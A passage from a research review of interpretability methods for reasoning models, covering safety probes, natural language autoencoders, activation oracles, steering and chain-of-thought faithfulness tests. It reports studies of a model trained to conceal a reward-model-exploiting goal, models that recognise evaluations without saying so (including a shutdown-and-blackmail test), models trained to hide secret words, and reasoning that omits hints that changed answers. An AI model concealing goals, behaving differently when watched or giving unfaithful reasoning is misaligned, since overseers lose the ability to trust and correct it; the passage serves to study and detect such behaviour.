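For harmful requests, researchers can use whether the model's response is safe as the label. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of harmful requests. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model respond, and had an automatic judge label the response safe or unsafe. A linear probe then predicted the label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of that sentence.

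They compared the probe with methods that read only the text, including GPT-4.1-nano and classifiers for harmful content. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses predicted safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe responses that the method found). They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how a method ranks the responses rather than on a single threshold. The table gives results for traces limited to 500 tokens on the StrongReject set of requests.

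| Model | F1: probe, best text method | Area under curve: probe, best text method |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1, 52.1 | 73.3, 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8, 46.8 | 58.6, 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1, 66.6 | 83.1, 76.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 56.3, 44.0 | 52.7, 53.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 58.0, 52.4 | 54.2, 61.1 |

The probe had the best F1 score for every model, but a text classifier ranked the responses better for the two R1-distilled models and almost as well for s1.1-14B, so part of the probe's F1 advantage may come from a better threshold. The researchers trained the probe to predict the response, whereas the harmful-content classifiers detected whether the trace itself was harmful. In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also did better than GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students.

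With s1.1-7B, the F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before the trace began to between 75 and 80 at its end. A probe given 30 to 40 sentences scored 50 to 60 when predicting the response 50 sentences later. The score at the start suggests that the probe partly detects which requests the model tends to refuse, much as a correctness probe can detect easy questions. Chan and colleagues note that the link may be only a correlation and that they tested only refusals. A model may also comply because it misjudges a request, as Qwen3-4B may have done with the prank call ideas.

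### Agent runs with dozens of steps

There is little evidence from longer runs. The closest studies track the state of an agent's work or the influence of a written plan, but none tracks a goal separately from these.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs in which two open-weight models read files, edited code and ran tests. The median run had 52 steps and 36,000 tokens. Linear probes predicted whether the current code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of up to 83% for one model and 73% for the other. The probes also did better than chance at predicting properties of the code up to about 25 steps ahead.

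Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models anticipate their future edits. But the median run contained only two edits, so the code often wouldn't have changed within 25 steps. A probe that detected easy tasks would also predict later success. Testing only the cases where an edit changed the outcome would distinguish anticipation from these simpler explanations.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, come closer to following a goal. They asked agents in a text-based household simulator to write a plan, then replayed the same run with the plan and the request for it removed. They compared the model's hidden states in the two versions just before each action, measuring the difference as 1 minus cosine similarity. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

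This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, because both histories contained the actions and written thoughts that followed from it, and the model could infer much of the plan from those. The two histories also differed in length. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew to about 0.13 over the run. Mehta and Datta also found that deleting most of the older messages cut success from 56.7% to 22.0%, and that keeping the plan didn't help (20.7%). The agent apparently needed other information from the deleted history.

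*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes more narrowly, to predict whether an agent will soon need to compress or recall earlier material. It does not claim that the agent uses the decoded signal.

### Translating a hidden state into words

All these probes need someone to choose a property in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a description of a hidden state in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method works as follows:

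1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record its hidden state h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way up the layers.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives h in the place where a word's vector would normally enter, and writes a few short paragraphs.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only these paragraphs and outputs a vector ĥ. The researchers cut this copy off at the layer that h came from.
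4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, while ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

The researchers measure the match by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

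At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a hidden state as input. The researchers therefore first fine-tune both copies on summaries of the text before each token. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being told to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The variance explained is 30–40% after this stage, and reinforcement learning raises it to 60–80%.

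Nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the match only slightly, which suggests the copies did not rely on one. Editing a description could also change the model's output, which is some evidence that the model uses the information described.

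A description can identify a hidden state without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system by Chalnev picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

Independent evidence supported some of the descriptions. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is one of the few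 cases where researchers have followed an unstated belief through a whole text and then found a likely cause.

NLAs have also helped to find a hidden goal. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data discovered this goal in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it might have supplied some of the information from its own training instead of reading it from the hidden state. This hardly matters to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that an NLA can read goals.

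### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention suspecting a test, but an NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

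To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in the description of at least one token. Anthropic reports that 16% of transcripts were test-aware in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never expressed any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

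These rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% per transcript would mean that only about 0.6% of descriptions contained a reference. Sampling can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions showed suspicion in fewer transcripts than the written text did, and it was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion.

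The researchers therefore use the rates only for comparisons. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. Steering Opus 4.6 along a direction for test awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. But steering also adds that direction to the hidden states the verbalizer reads, so these results show that an NLA can detect such a signal but don't measure how often it occurs naturally.

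It is also hard to tell a belief from a topic. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model might recognise a familiar format without concluding that anyone is testing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that the comparisons show some internal state tracking the difference between evaluation and deployment. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that the model believes it is being tested.

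*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) proposes a way to label when a model has recognised an evaluation. It describes a model that then adds an otherwise meaningless marker to its response but never mentions the evaluation in words. Researchers could compare an NLA's descriptions with the marker, though the results might not carry over to a model that hasn't learned to use one.

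### Answering questions about a hidden state

An activation oracle also produces text from hidden states, but it answers a specific question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take hidden states as input, along with questions such as what goal the model that produced them has. In one example, a model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the word and the model's goal. Training on a wider range of tasks improved the oracles.

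With an activation oracle, a researcher doesn't have to train a new probe for each question, but the question itself can suggest an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden state and answer from that text alone. An oracle asked whether a model suspects it is being tested could recover the outline of a strange scenario and guess "yes". In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, small changes to a question's wording changed oracles' scores by up to 10%.

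Fine-tuning an oracle on the model under investigation can make it worse at detecting what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words while giving hints about it. An oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a version that hid a different word, and to 35% for oracles trained on a version that hid the same word. The gap was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

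Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the failure came from turning that information into an answer. Perhaps the word was present throughout their training but never useful for answering the questions, so the oracles learned to ignore it. An oracle might miss a persistent goal for the same reason. An auditor should therefore avoid training an oracle only on the model being audited, and should treat the oracle's failure to find a goal as weak evidence that the model has none.

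### Invented details and long traces

NLA descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model suspects or wants this way.

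Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the descriptions from an NLA for Qwen3-8B by adding a reward for accuracy at the end of training. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A better match did not always mean more useful descriptions. Descriptions of how the model had solved a mathematics problem improved early in training and then got worse, even as the match continued to improve.

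Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trace part of the problem to the squared-error training objective. It rewards a single best guess at the hidden state, so it can't distinguish two descriptions that fit different ranges of hidden states with the same average. Their alternative, which models the whole range, kept the benefits of the original training and slowed the growth in false claims.

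Compute is a more basic obstacle to following a goal over a long run. A standard NLA reads one token at a time and generates about 500 tokens for each, so covering a 5,000-token reasoning trace would take 2.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Reading only a sample of the tokens takes less compute but can miss a brief thought.

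Averaging hidden states before describing them also takes less compute. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on tasks where a tool was broken and the model invented a result. Signs of the invention became easier to find as the averaging window widened, until it extended beyond the invented text. But a secret word the model represented mainly at the start of its turn became harder to find each time the window widened. Averaging might therefore work for a goal the model represents across most tokens but fail for one it represents only when making a decision.

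Little is known about how well NLAs work on reasoning traces. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained one for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, using web text and chats. It explained 63% of the variance on new web text and chats but only 30% on 456 positions from reasoning traces. The descriptions still contained useful information. Just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", 44% of them included that word, compared with 2% before an ordinary paragraph. In one case, the NLA correctly described the model as having found a contradiction but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the trace.

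The drop from 63% to 30% may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The measure divides the error by how much the hidden states vary, so if hidden states in reasoning traces are more alike than those in web text, the same error gives a lower score. The NLA was also trained without reasoning traces, and adding some might close much of the gap.

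## What happens when the state is changed during a long generation?

Steering can control a model, but it also tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. If steering changes nothing, the model may not use that information, or the researchers may have picked the wrong layer, token or strength. In a long trace, how long the change lasts also matters.

### How an edit can outlast the token where it is made

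Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. An edit at one token can reach later tokens through the attention cache, because the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the altered state. It may also change the next word, and with it the text that the model continues. If both effects are weak, the behaviour changes only for as long as the researchers keep adding the vector. An edit to the last hidden state can act only through the text, because no layer remains above it to pass the change on.

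Researchers can add the vector once, at every token, or only at certain places, such as paragraph breaks. They can also let the strength decay. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ,

where t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set the speed of the decay. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength drops to 75 at the second token and below 1 by the ninth. Xie introduced the decay because constant steering sometimes made Gemma-2 models repeat themselves ("Since Since Since"). Strengths from different papers aren't directly comparable, because some researchers scale v to the length of the hidden state and others don't.

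### Changing an answer without changing the state behind it

Steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives one example of steering that recreates this state and one of steering that doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they changed the hidden state to represent the opposite value but left the written token unchanged.

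In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers swapped the next move for another, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore changed the value the model was computing with, not just its answer.

In the first version, 94% of the effect passed through a single attention connection at layer 22, which is direct evidence that the change travelled through the cache. The model then wrote down a state that followed from the altered value, so the text could carry the change forward from there. In the second version, the model generated its own trace and stayed on the altered course about 86% of the time at each of the next three states.

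Their other experiment used function vectors, which summarise a task such as translating from English to Spanish. Researchers build one by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples. Shih and colleagues added these vectors to prompts whose examples were mismatched. The task was translation for a Llama model and past tenses for a Qwen model. As a reference, they patched in the final token's hidden states from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every layer above it.

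The function vector produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Patching in the correct hidden state at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2%. The vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the hidden states of the two kinds of prompt, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to that length. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the correct one when both had the same length. Successful steering with a very large vector is therefore weak evidence about what the model does on its own, particularly without such controls.

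Shih and colleagues also added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. Subtracting the vector early cancelled the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where the comparison vectors also began to change the answer. This experiment followed the vector through the layers at one prompt token, so it doesn't show how long steering lasts over thousands of generated tokens. The patching results come from one favourable setting per model, and the relevant information may also have been spread over earlier tokens.

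### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusal of harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats for mathematics problems. Steering only these tokens often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, and did less damage to general ability. Gradually reducing the steering strength gave more control in several cases, but it didn't consistently improve both control and ability.

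In one example, they steered only the last token of a request for help making a synthetic opioid. The model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The opening word alone could explain the rest of the refusal, since a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

The effect on answer format is more surprising, because the model wrote out its reasoning before it reached the answer. The edited state might have affected the format through the attention cache, or steering might have done so by changing the wording of the reasoning. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to give the model the steered reasoning without editing its state. If the answer had the same format as under steering, the text alone would be enough to produce the effect.

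A short intervention can also be a strong one. For a single attention head, adding λv at a set of tokens has roughly the same effect as adding βv at just one of them, token j, if

β = λ Σ aᵢ / aⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of token i, and the sum runs over the set. If the set receives five times as much attention as token j, β has to be five times λ. The formula assumes that steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test on OLMo 3 7B with 128 steered tokens, the strength calculated from the formula gave the closest match of those tried.

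Refusal, tone and format can all follow from a choice made early in the response. But a reasoning model may choose dozens of times in one trace whether to check its work, and changing the state early may not be enough to control those later choices.

### Disturbed attention in long contexts

Some kinds of steering weaken as the context grows. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find a fact hidden in a long text while steering it to put its reply in quotation marks. They compared ordinary query steering, which adds a vector to the attention queries, with a repaired version called SKOP.

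| Method | Quotation marks used, 1,000 tokens | Quotation marks used, 16,000 tokens | Fact found, 1,000 tokens | Fact found, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Query steering | 88.5% | 36.4% | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| SKOP | 84.6% | 71.6% | 99.8% | 88.2% |

The explanation they propose is that steering disturbs attention. Adding λr to a query changes the attention score of token j by

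λ r·kⱼ / √d,

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. If every score rose by the same amount, the attention weights would stay the same, so the vector can act only by favouring some tokens over others. Suppose that the tokens the model needs hold 80% of the attention. If steering raises the scores of all the other tokens by 1, that share falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2e), or about 60%. In one failure, the steered model said that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

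SKOP removes the part of the steering vector that causes this shift. Luo and colleagues identified the tokens that together received 80% of a head's attention on ordinary tasks. They found the main directions in which these tokens' keys differed from the other tokens' keys, and removed those directions from the vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. A cruder repair, which protected the attention weights of all tokens, removed most of the steering effect along with the shift.

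On short texts, SKOP kept more than 95% of the control that ordinary query steering gives. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2% without steering, 66.6% with SKOP and 22.5% with ordinary query steering.

Disturbed attention explains the missed facts more directly than the missing quotation marks. But SKOP did better than ordinary query steering on both measures from 4,000 tokens upwards, so the two problems may well have the same cause. The long texts in this test were prompts, and a model's own reasoning might behave differently. SKOP also corrects only for changes to queries. A vector added to the hidden state changes the keys, the values and the later layers too, so it could disturb attention in ways that SKOP doesn't correct.

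### Removing doubt at paragraph breaks

VERS applies steering repeatedly within reasoning traces. Vitenko built its direction with the natural language autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B, which translates hidden states into text and back:

1. In a single trace, Vitenko took the hidden states at 35 paragraph breaks that came just before an expression of doubt.
2. The autoencoder described each state, ending with a prediction of what the model would write next.
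3. Vitenko replaced this prediction with a fixed sentence about continuing the derivation.
4. The autoencoder turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. The average difference between them, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction N.

While the model reasons, VERS adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N.

At α = 1, the setting for the smallest model, the added vector has the same length as the hidden state. For larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko translated N with a linear map and chose a new strength. The descriptions may not be needed, since hand-written sentences might produce a similar direction, but this is untested.

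| Model size and questions | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 45.8% | −0.82 points |
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.05 points |
| 1.7B, competition problems | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8B, competition problems | 11.1% | −3.2 points |
| 30B, competition problems | 11.6% | −5.4 points |
| 235B, competition problems | 22.5% | −5.6 points |

Random vectors of the same length didn't shorten the answers, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction. But asking the model to be concise cut token use on GSM8K by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points, which makes VERS hard to recommend for easy questions.

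The accuracy loss on MATH-500 grew from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. This would be expected if steering removed checks that harder problems need. Steering may also have disrupted the model in other ways, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

In an earlier test, Vitenko added a similar direction at every paragraph break and found no fading. Between the 31st and 50th paragraphs, none of the steered paragraphs began with an expression of doubt, compared with 46.8% without steering and 43.1% with a random vector. Breaks made up about 3% to 5% of the tokens, so the 50th paragraph came after only about 1,000 to 1,700 tokens. The count also missed doubts expressed in Chinese or without the usual words. Because Vitenko added the direction at every break, the test doesn't show whether adding it once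 would have a lasting effect.

Another test measured how much earlier edits affect later tokens through the attention cache. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the added vectors, keeping the text the same. For tokens directly after a steered break, the probability typically changed by a factor of 793. Of the other tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cache, 99.1% changed in probability by no more than about 20%. VERS therefore seems to work mainly by changing how a paragraph begins, and the changed text then influences what the model writes next.

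But most tokens are almost fully predictable from the words before them, so their probabilities would barely move anyway. The remaining 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer, and some of these could be points where the reasoning might have gone differently.

VERS also provides evidence on whether reasoning is still useful once an answer seems settled. Vitenko used 387 questions, nearly all from GSM8K and many of them difficult for this model, and treated an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed. From that point, the same text continued in different ways:

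| After the answer settles | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the reasoning and let the model answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Reason normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Reason with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |

The later reasoning corrected a fair number of answers, so it was not safe to stop after four matching answers. VERS removed three quarters of that reasoning without a clear loss, though a loss of up to 3.2 points is within the uncertainty.

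### Why predicting useful checks did not help

Ideally, steering would remove only the checks that a model doesn't need. Vitenko called a check useful if the forced answer was wrong before it and right afterwards. Only 1.8% of checks met this definition. In another 41%, the answer was right both before and after, and most of the rest left a wrong answer in place.

A probe at each paragraph break predicted whether a useful check was about to begin, with an AUROC of 84%. Vitenko used it to pause the steering before such checks, and compared this with pausing equally often at random. Probe-guided pausing saved fewer tokens than random pausing (20.1% against 29.5%). Its accuracy was also 1.0 point lower, though that difference is within the noise. A direction built only from unnecessary checks did no better than N, and was almost identical to one built from useful checks (cosine similarity 0.98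 to 0.99).

This failure may be partly because useful checks are rare. Suppose 1% of paragraph breaks come before a useful check, and the probe catches 76% of these with a false-alarm rate of 24%, which is typical of an AUROC of 84%. In 1,000 breaks, it would pause the steering before about 8 useful checks and at about 240 other breaks.

The probe may also have learned to recognise checks in general, because most of the breaks it had to reject came before ordinary paragraphs. A second probe, which had to separate useful checks from unnecessary ones, had an AUROC of only 75%. A gate that responds to any check would pause the steering where steering saves the most tokens, which would explain why random pauses did better.

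Adding more doubt didn't help either. When Vitenko subtracted N at a quarter of full strength, the number of doubting paragraphs per trace nearly doubled, from 28.7 to 53.2, but accuracy didn't clearly change.

### Directions for correctness that do not improve reasoning

The broadest search for a direction that makes reasoning more accurate did not find one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters to play a number game they call ChainSearch. The model has to reach a target by combining numbers from a list of six, for example 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It might try 6 × 75 = 450, write "BACK" to return to the original numbers, and then find 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The model solved about 71% of problems.

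Linear probes on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 94% by the end of the trace. The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of direction: the probe weights, the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers, and a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely. They tested 236 conditions, varying the layer, component, token, strength and frequency of steering.

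None of the three improved accuracy reliably. In the best results from one comparison on 256 problems, the difference in averages corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, and the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

The samples are small enough that a modest benefit could go undetected in a single condition. Five corrections and three losses are a net gain of 0.8 points, with an uncertainty of about 2 points in either direction. The result is convincing because there was no consistent benefit across many conditions.

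Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether steering kept the target within reach after each move, but their example of a dead end is wrong. They say that 425 is out of reach after 6 × 75 = 450, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. Similar mistakes in their labels would make the results on reachability less reliable, but wouldn't affect the results on final answers, which don't depend on those labels.

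Such a small model suits this question because the researchers could examine every component and controlled all of its training data, so the probes couldn't be detecting answers memorised from a public test. But the model has learned only one way of searching, so steering it may have no better method to bring out. Larger models have more methods available. Xie found that steering a single SAE feature made base Gemma-2 models solve mathematics problems step by step and improved their results. The steering vector brought out this behaviour without any information about whether a particular answer was right.

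ChainSearch therefore can't rule out that a large reasoning model has a helpful correctness direction. But it shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee one, and Vitenko's failure to spare the useful checks in Qwen3 suggests the same.

### Why a single vector cannot carry an answer

One likely reason is that the right next step depends on the problem, whereas the steering vector is always the same. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) found a similar limit when trying to store what users had said. Jumle recorded how a statement changed the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models, then added that change to the models' hidden states in a later conversation that didn't contain the statement.

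Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, carried over weakly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the memory moved replies towards the preference by 0.20 and 0.11 in the two models, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the prompt stated the preference. Facts hardly carried over. A model with a stored memory of a dog called Pepper might reply "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". At most 15% of replies used the facts properly, compared with 96% to 98% when the facts were in the prompt.

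According to Jumle, attention recomputes what a statement means for each question, whereas a stored vector is a fixed average that keeps only what is the same for every question. A preference for vegetarian food affects most questions about meals in the same way, but a dog's name matters only at one point in a sentence. The replies were short and the models' reasoning mode was off, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long trace would make better use of the vector.

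If this explanation is right, a vector made for one question should do more. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested such vectors on 25 tasks. They had a model write out its reasoning, then patched the hidden states from this trace, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for only the answer. The patch produced the correct answer for 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

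For each question, they averaged the successful states (c⁺) and the unsuccessful ones (c⁻) and calculated

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

They then turned the last hidden state of the short prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model continue.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46% | 52% |
| Write out the reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Answer directly, with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
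| Answer directly, with the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

With the question's own direction, the models wrote only 19 tokens on average, about a tenth of the usual length. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which states were successful, so these accuracies don't measure what the models could achieve unaided. On a yes/no question, any state that flips a wrong answer counts as a success, and there are about 200 tokens to try in each trace. Luck is a less likely explanation for the arithmetic results. In one problem, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after writing out its reasoning, but with the question's own direction it gave the correct answer, 48.

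A task's average direction brought no gain, even on the questions used to build it. To be useful, the method would have to find a question's direction without knowing the answer. A linear probe might help, since it distinguished successful from unsuccessful states on new questions with an average AUROC of 84% for Llama and 80% for Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead suggest training a model to predict the direction from the question, but leave this to future work.

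## Does the written reasoning give the real reasons for the answer?

Knowing when a model settled on its answer doesn't tell us why it chose that answer. A trace can be performative and still give the true reason, as when a model recalls a fact immediately and then writes at length about it. A model can also reach its answer only at the end of a trace that leaves out what decided it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it gives the real reasons, but they test for different properties, and a trace can have one without another. Some tests check whether the trace mentions a factor that changed the answer, some check whether altering the trace alters the answer, and others check whether the written steps match the steps the model computes internally.

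### The hint test

A researcher has to know a cause of the model's answer to check whether the trace omits it, and the hint test supplies one. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a suggestion added, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer changes from A to B, the suggestion probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the trace gives the suggestion as a reason.

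Young (2026) recounts the history of the method in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggestions of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. That same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted traces from Claude models, and found that the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

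Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the early figures don't hold for reasoning models in general. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with others and 35.5% for hints that appealed to its tendency to stay consistent.

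These rates depend on the method used to judge whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on the first of these hint types some of them agreed barely more often than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and seldom describe how the model reached them. A keyword search also counts traces that mention the hint only to dismiss it.

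Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance. Almost any addition to a prompt can change the answer when two options are close, and with four options, a random switch would pick the suggested one about a third of the time.

### Detecting a hint that the trace does not mention

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for the influence of hints in hidden states. They tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. They wrote a separate prompt hinting at each option and compared the response with the model's answer to the plain question. If the hint points to B, the labels are as follows:

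| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A, C or D | B |
| Resistant | A, C or D | The same as before |
| Aligned | B | B |

Resistant responses are easy to recognise because their answer isn't the hinted one. Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted answer, and in both cases the model may argue for that answer in its trace without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter when the hint was an answer attributed to the model, so the model may have referred to the hint openly in some of those traces.

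Their probe reads a single hidden state, either just before the trace or at its last token. It scores a hidden state x by its similarity to each training example x′:

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L).

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. Training repeats ten times, each time giving more weight to the directions along which the probe's prediction changes most. The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the prompt, the whole trace, the answer and a description of the hint.

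The probe that ran before any reasoning had about the same AUROC as the monitor for telling motivated from aligned responses. The probe at the end of the trace did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma but only narrowly for Llama. Nobody knows before the reasoning whether the model will resist, so Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to separate motivated responses from both aligned responses and those in which the model resists. These probes had AUROCs between 65% and 82%.

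A probe could do well on the main task by recognising correct answers, without detecting motivated reasoning. When the model's answer is the hinted option, the label depends only on whether the model would have chosen that option without the hint, and a capable model usually chooses the correct one. Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-option questions without a hint and follows 40% of the hints that contradict its own answer. Flagging every response in which the hinted option is wrong would catch 90% of the motivated responses and wrongly flag 30% of the aligned ones, for an AUROC of 80%. The monitor could use the same shortcut if it can solve the questions. Testing both only on hints towards wrong options would remove most of this advantage.

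Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained classifiers to identify which option the hint had named. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the trace, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

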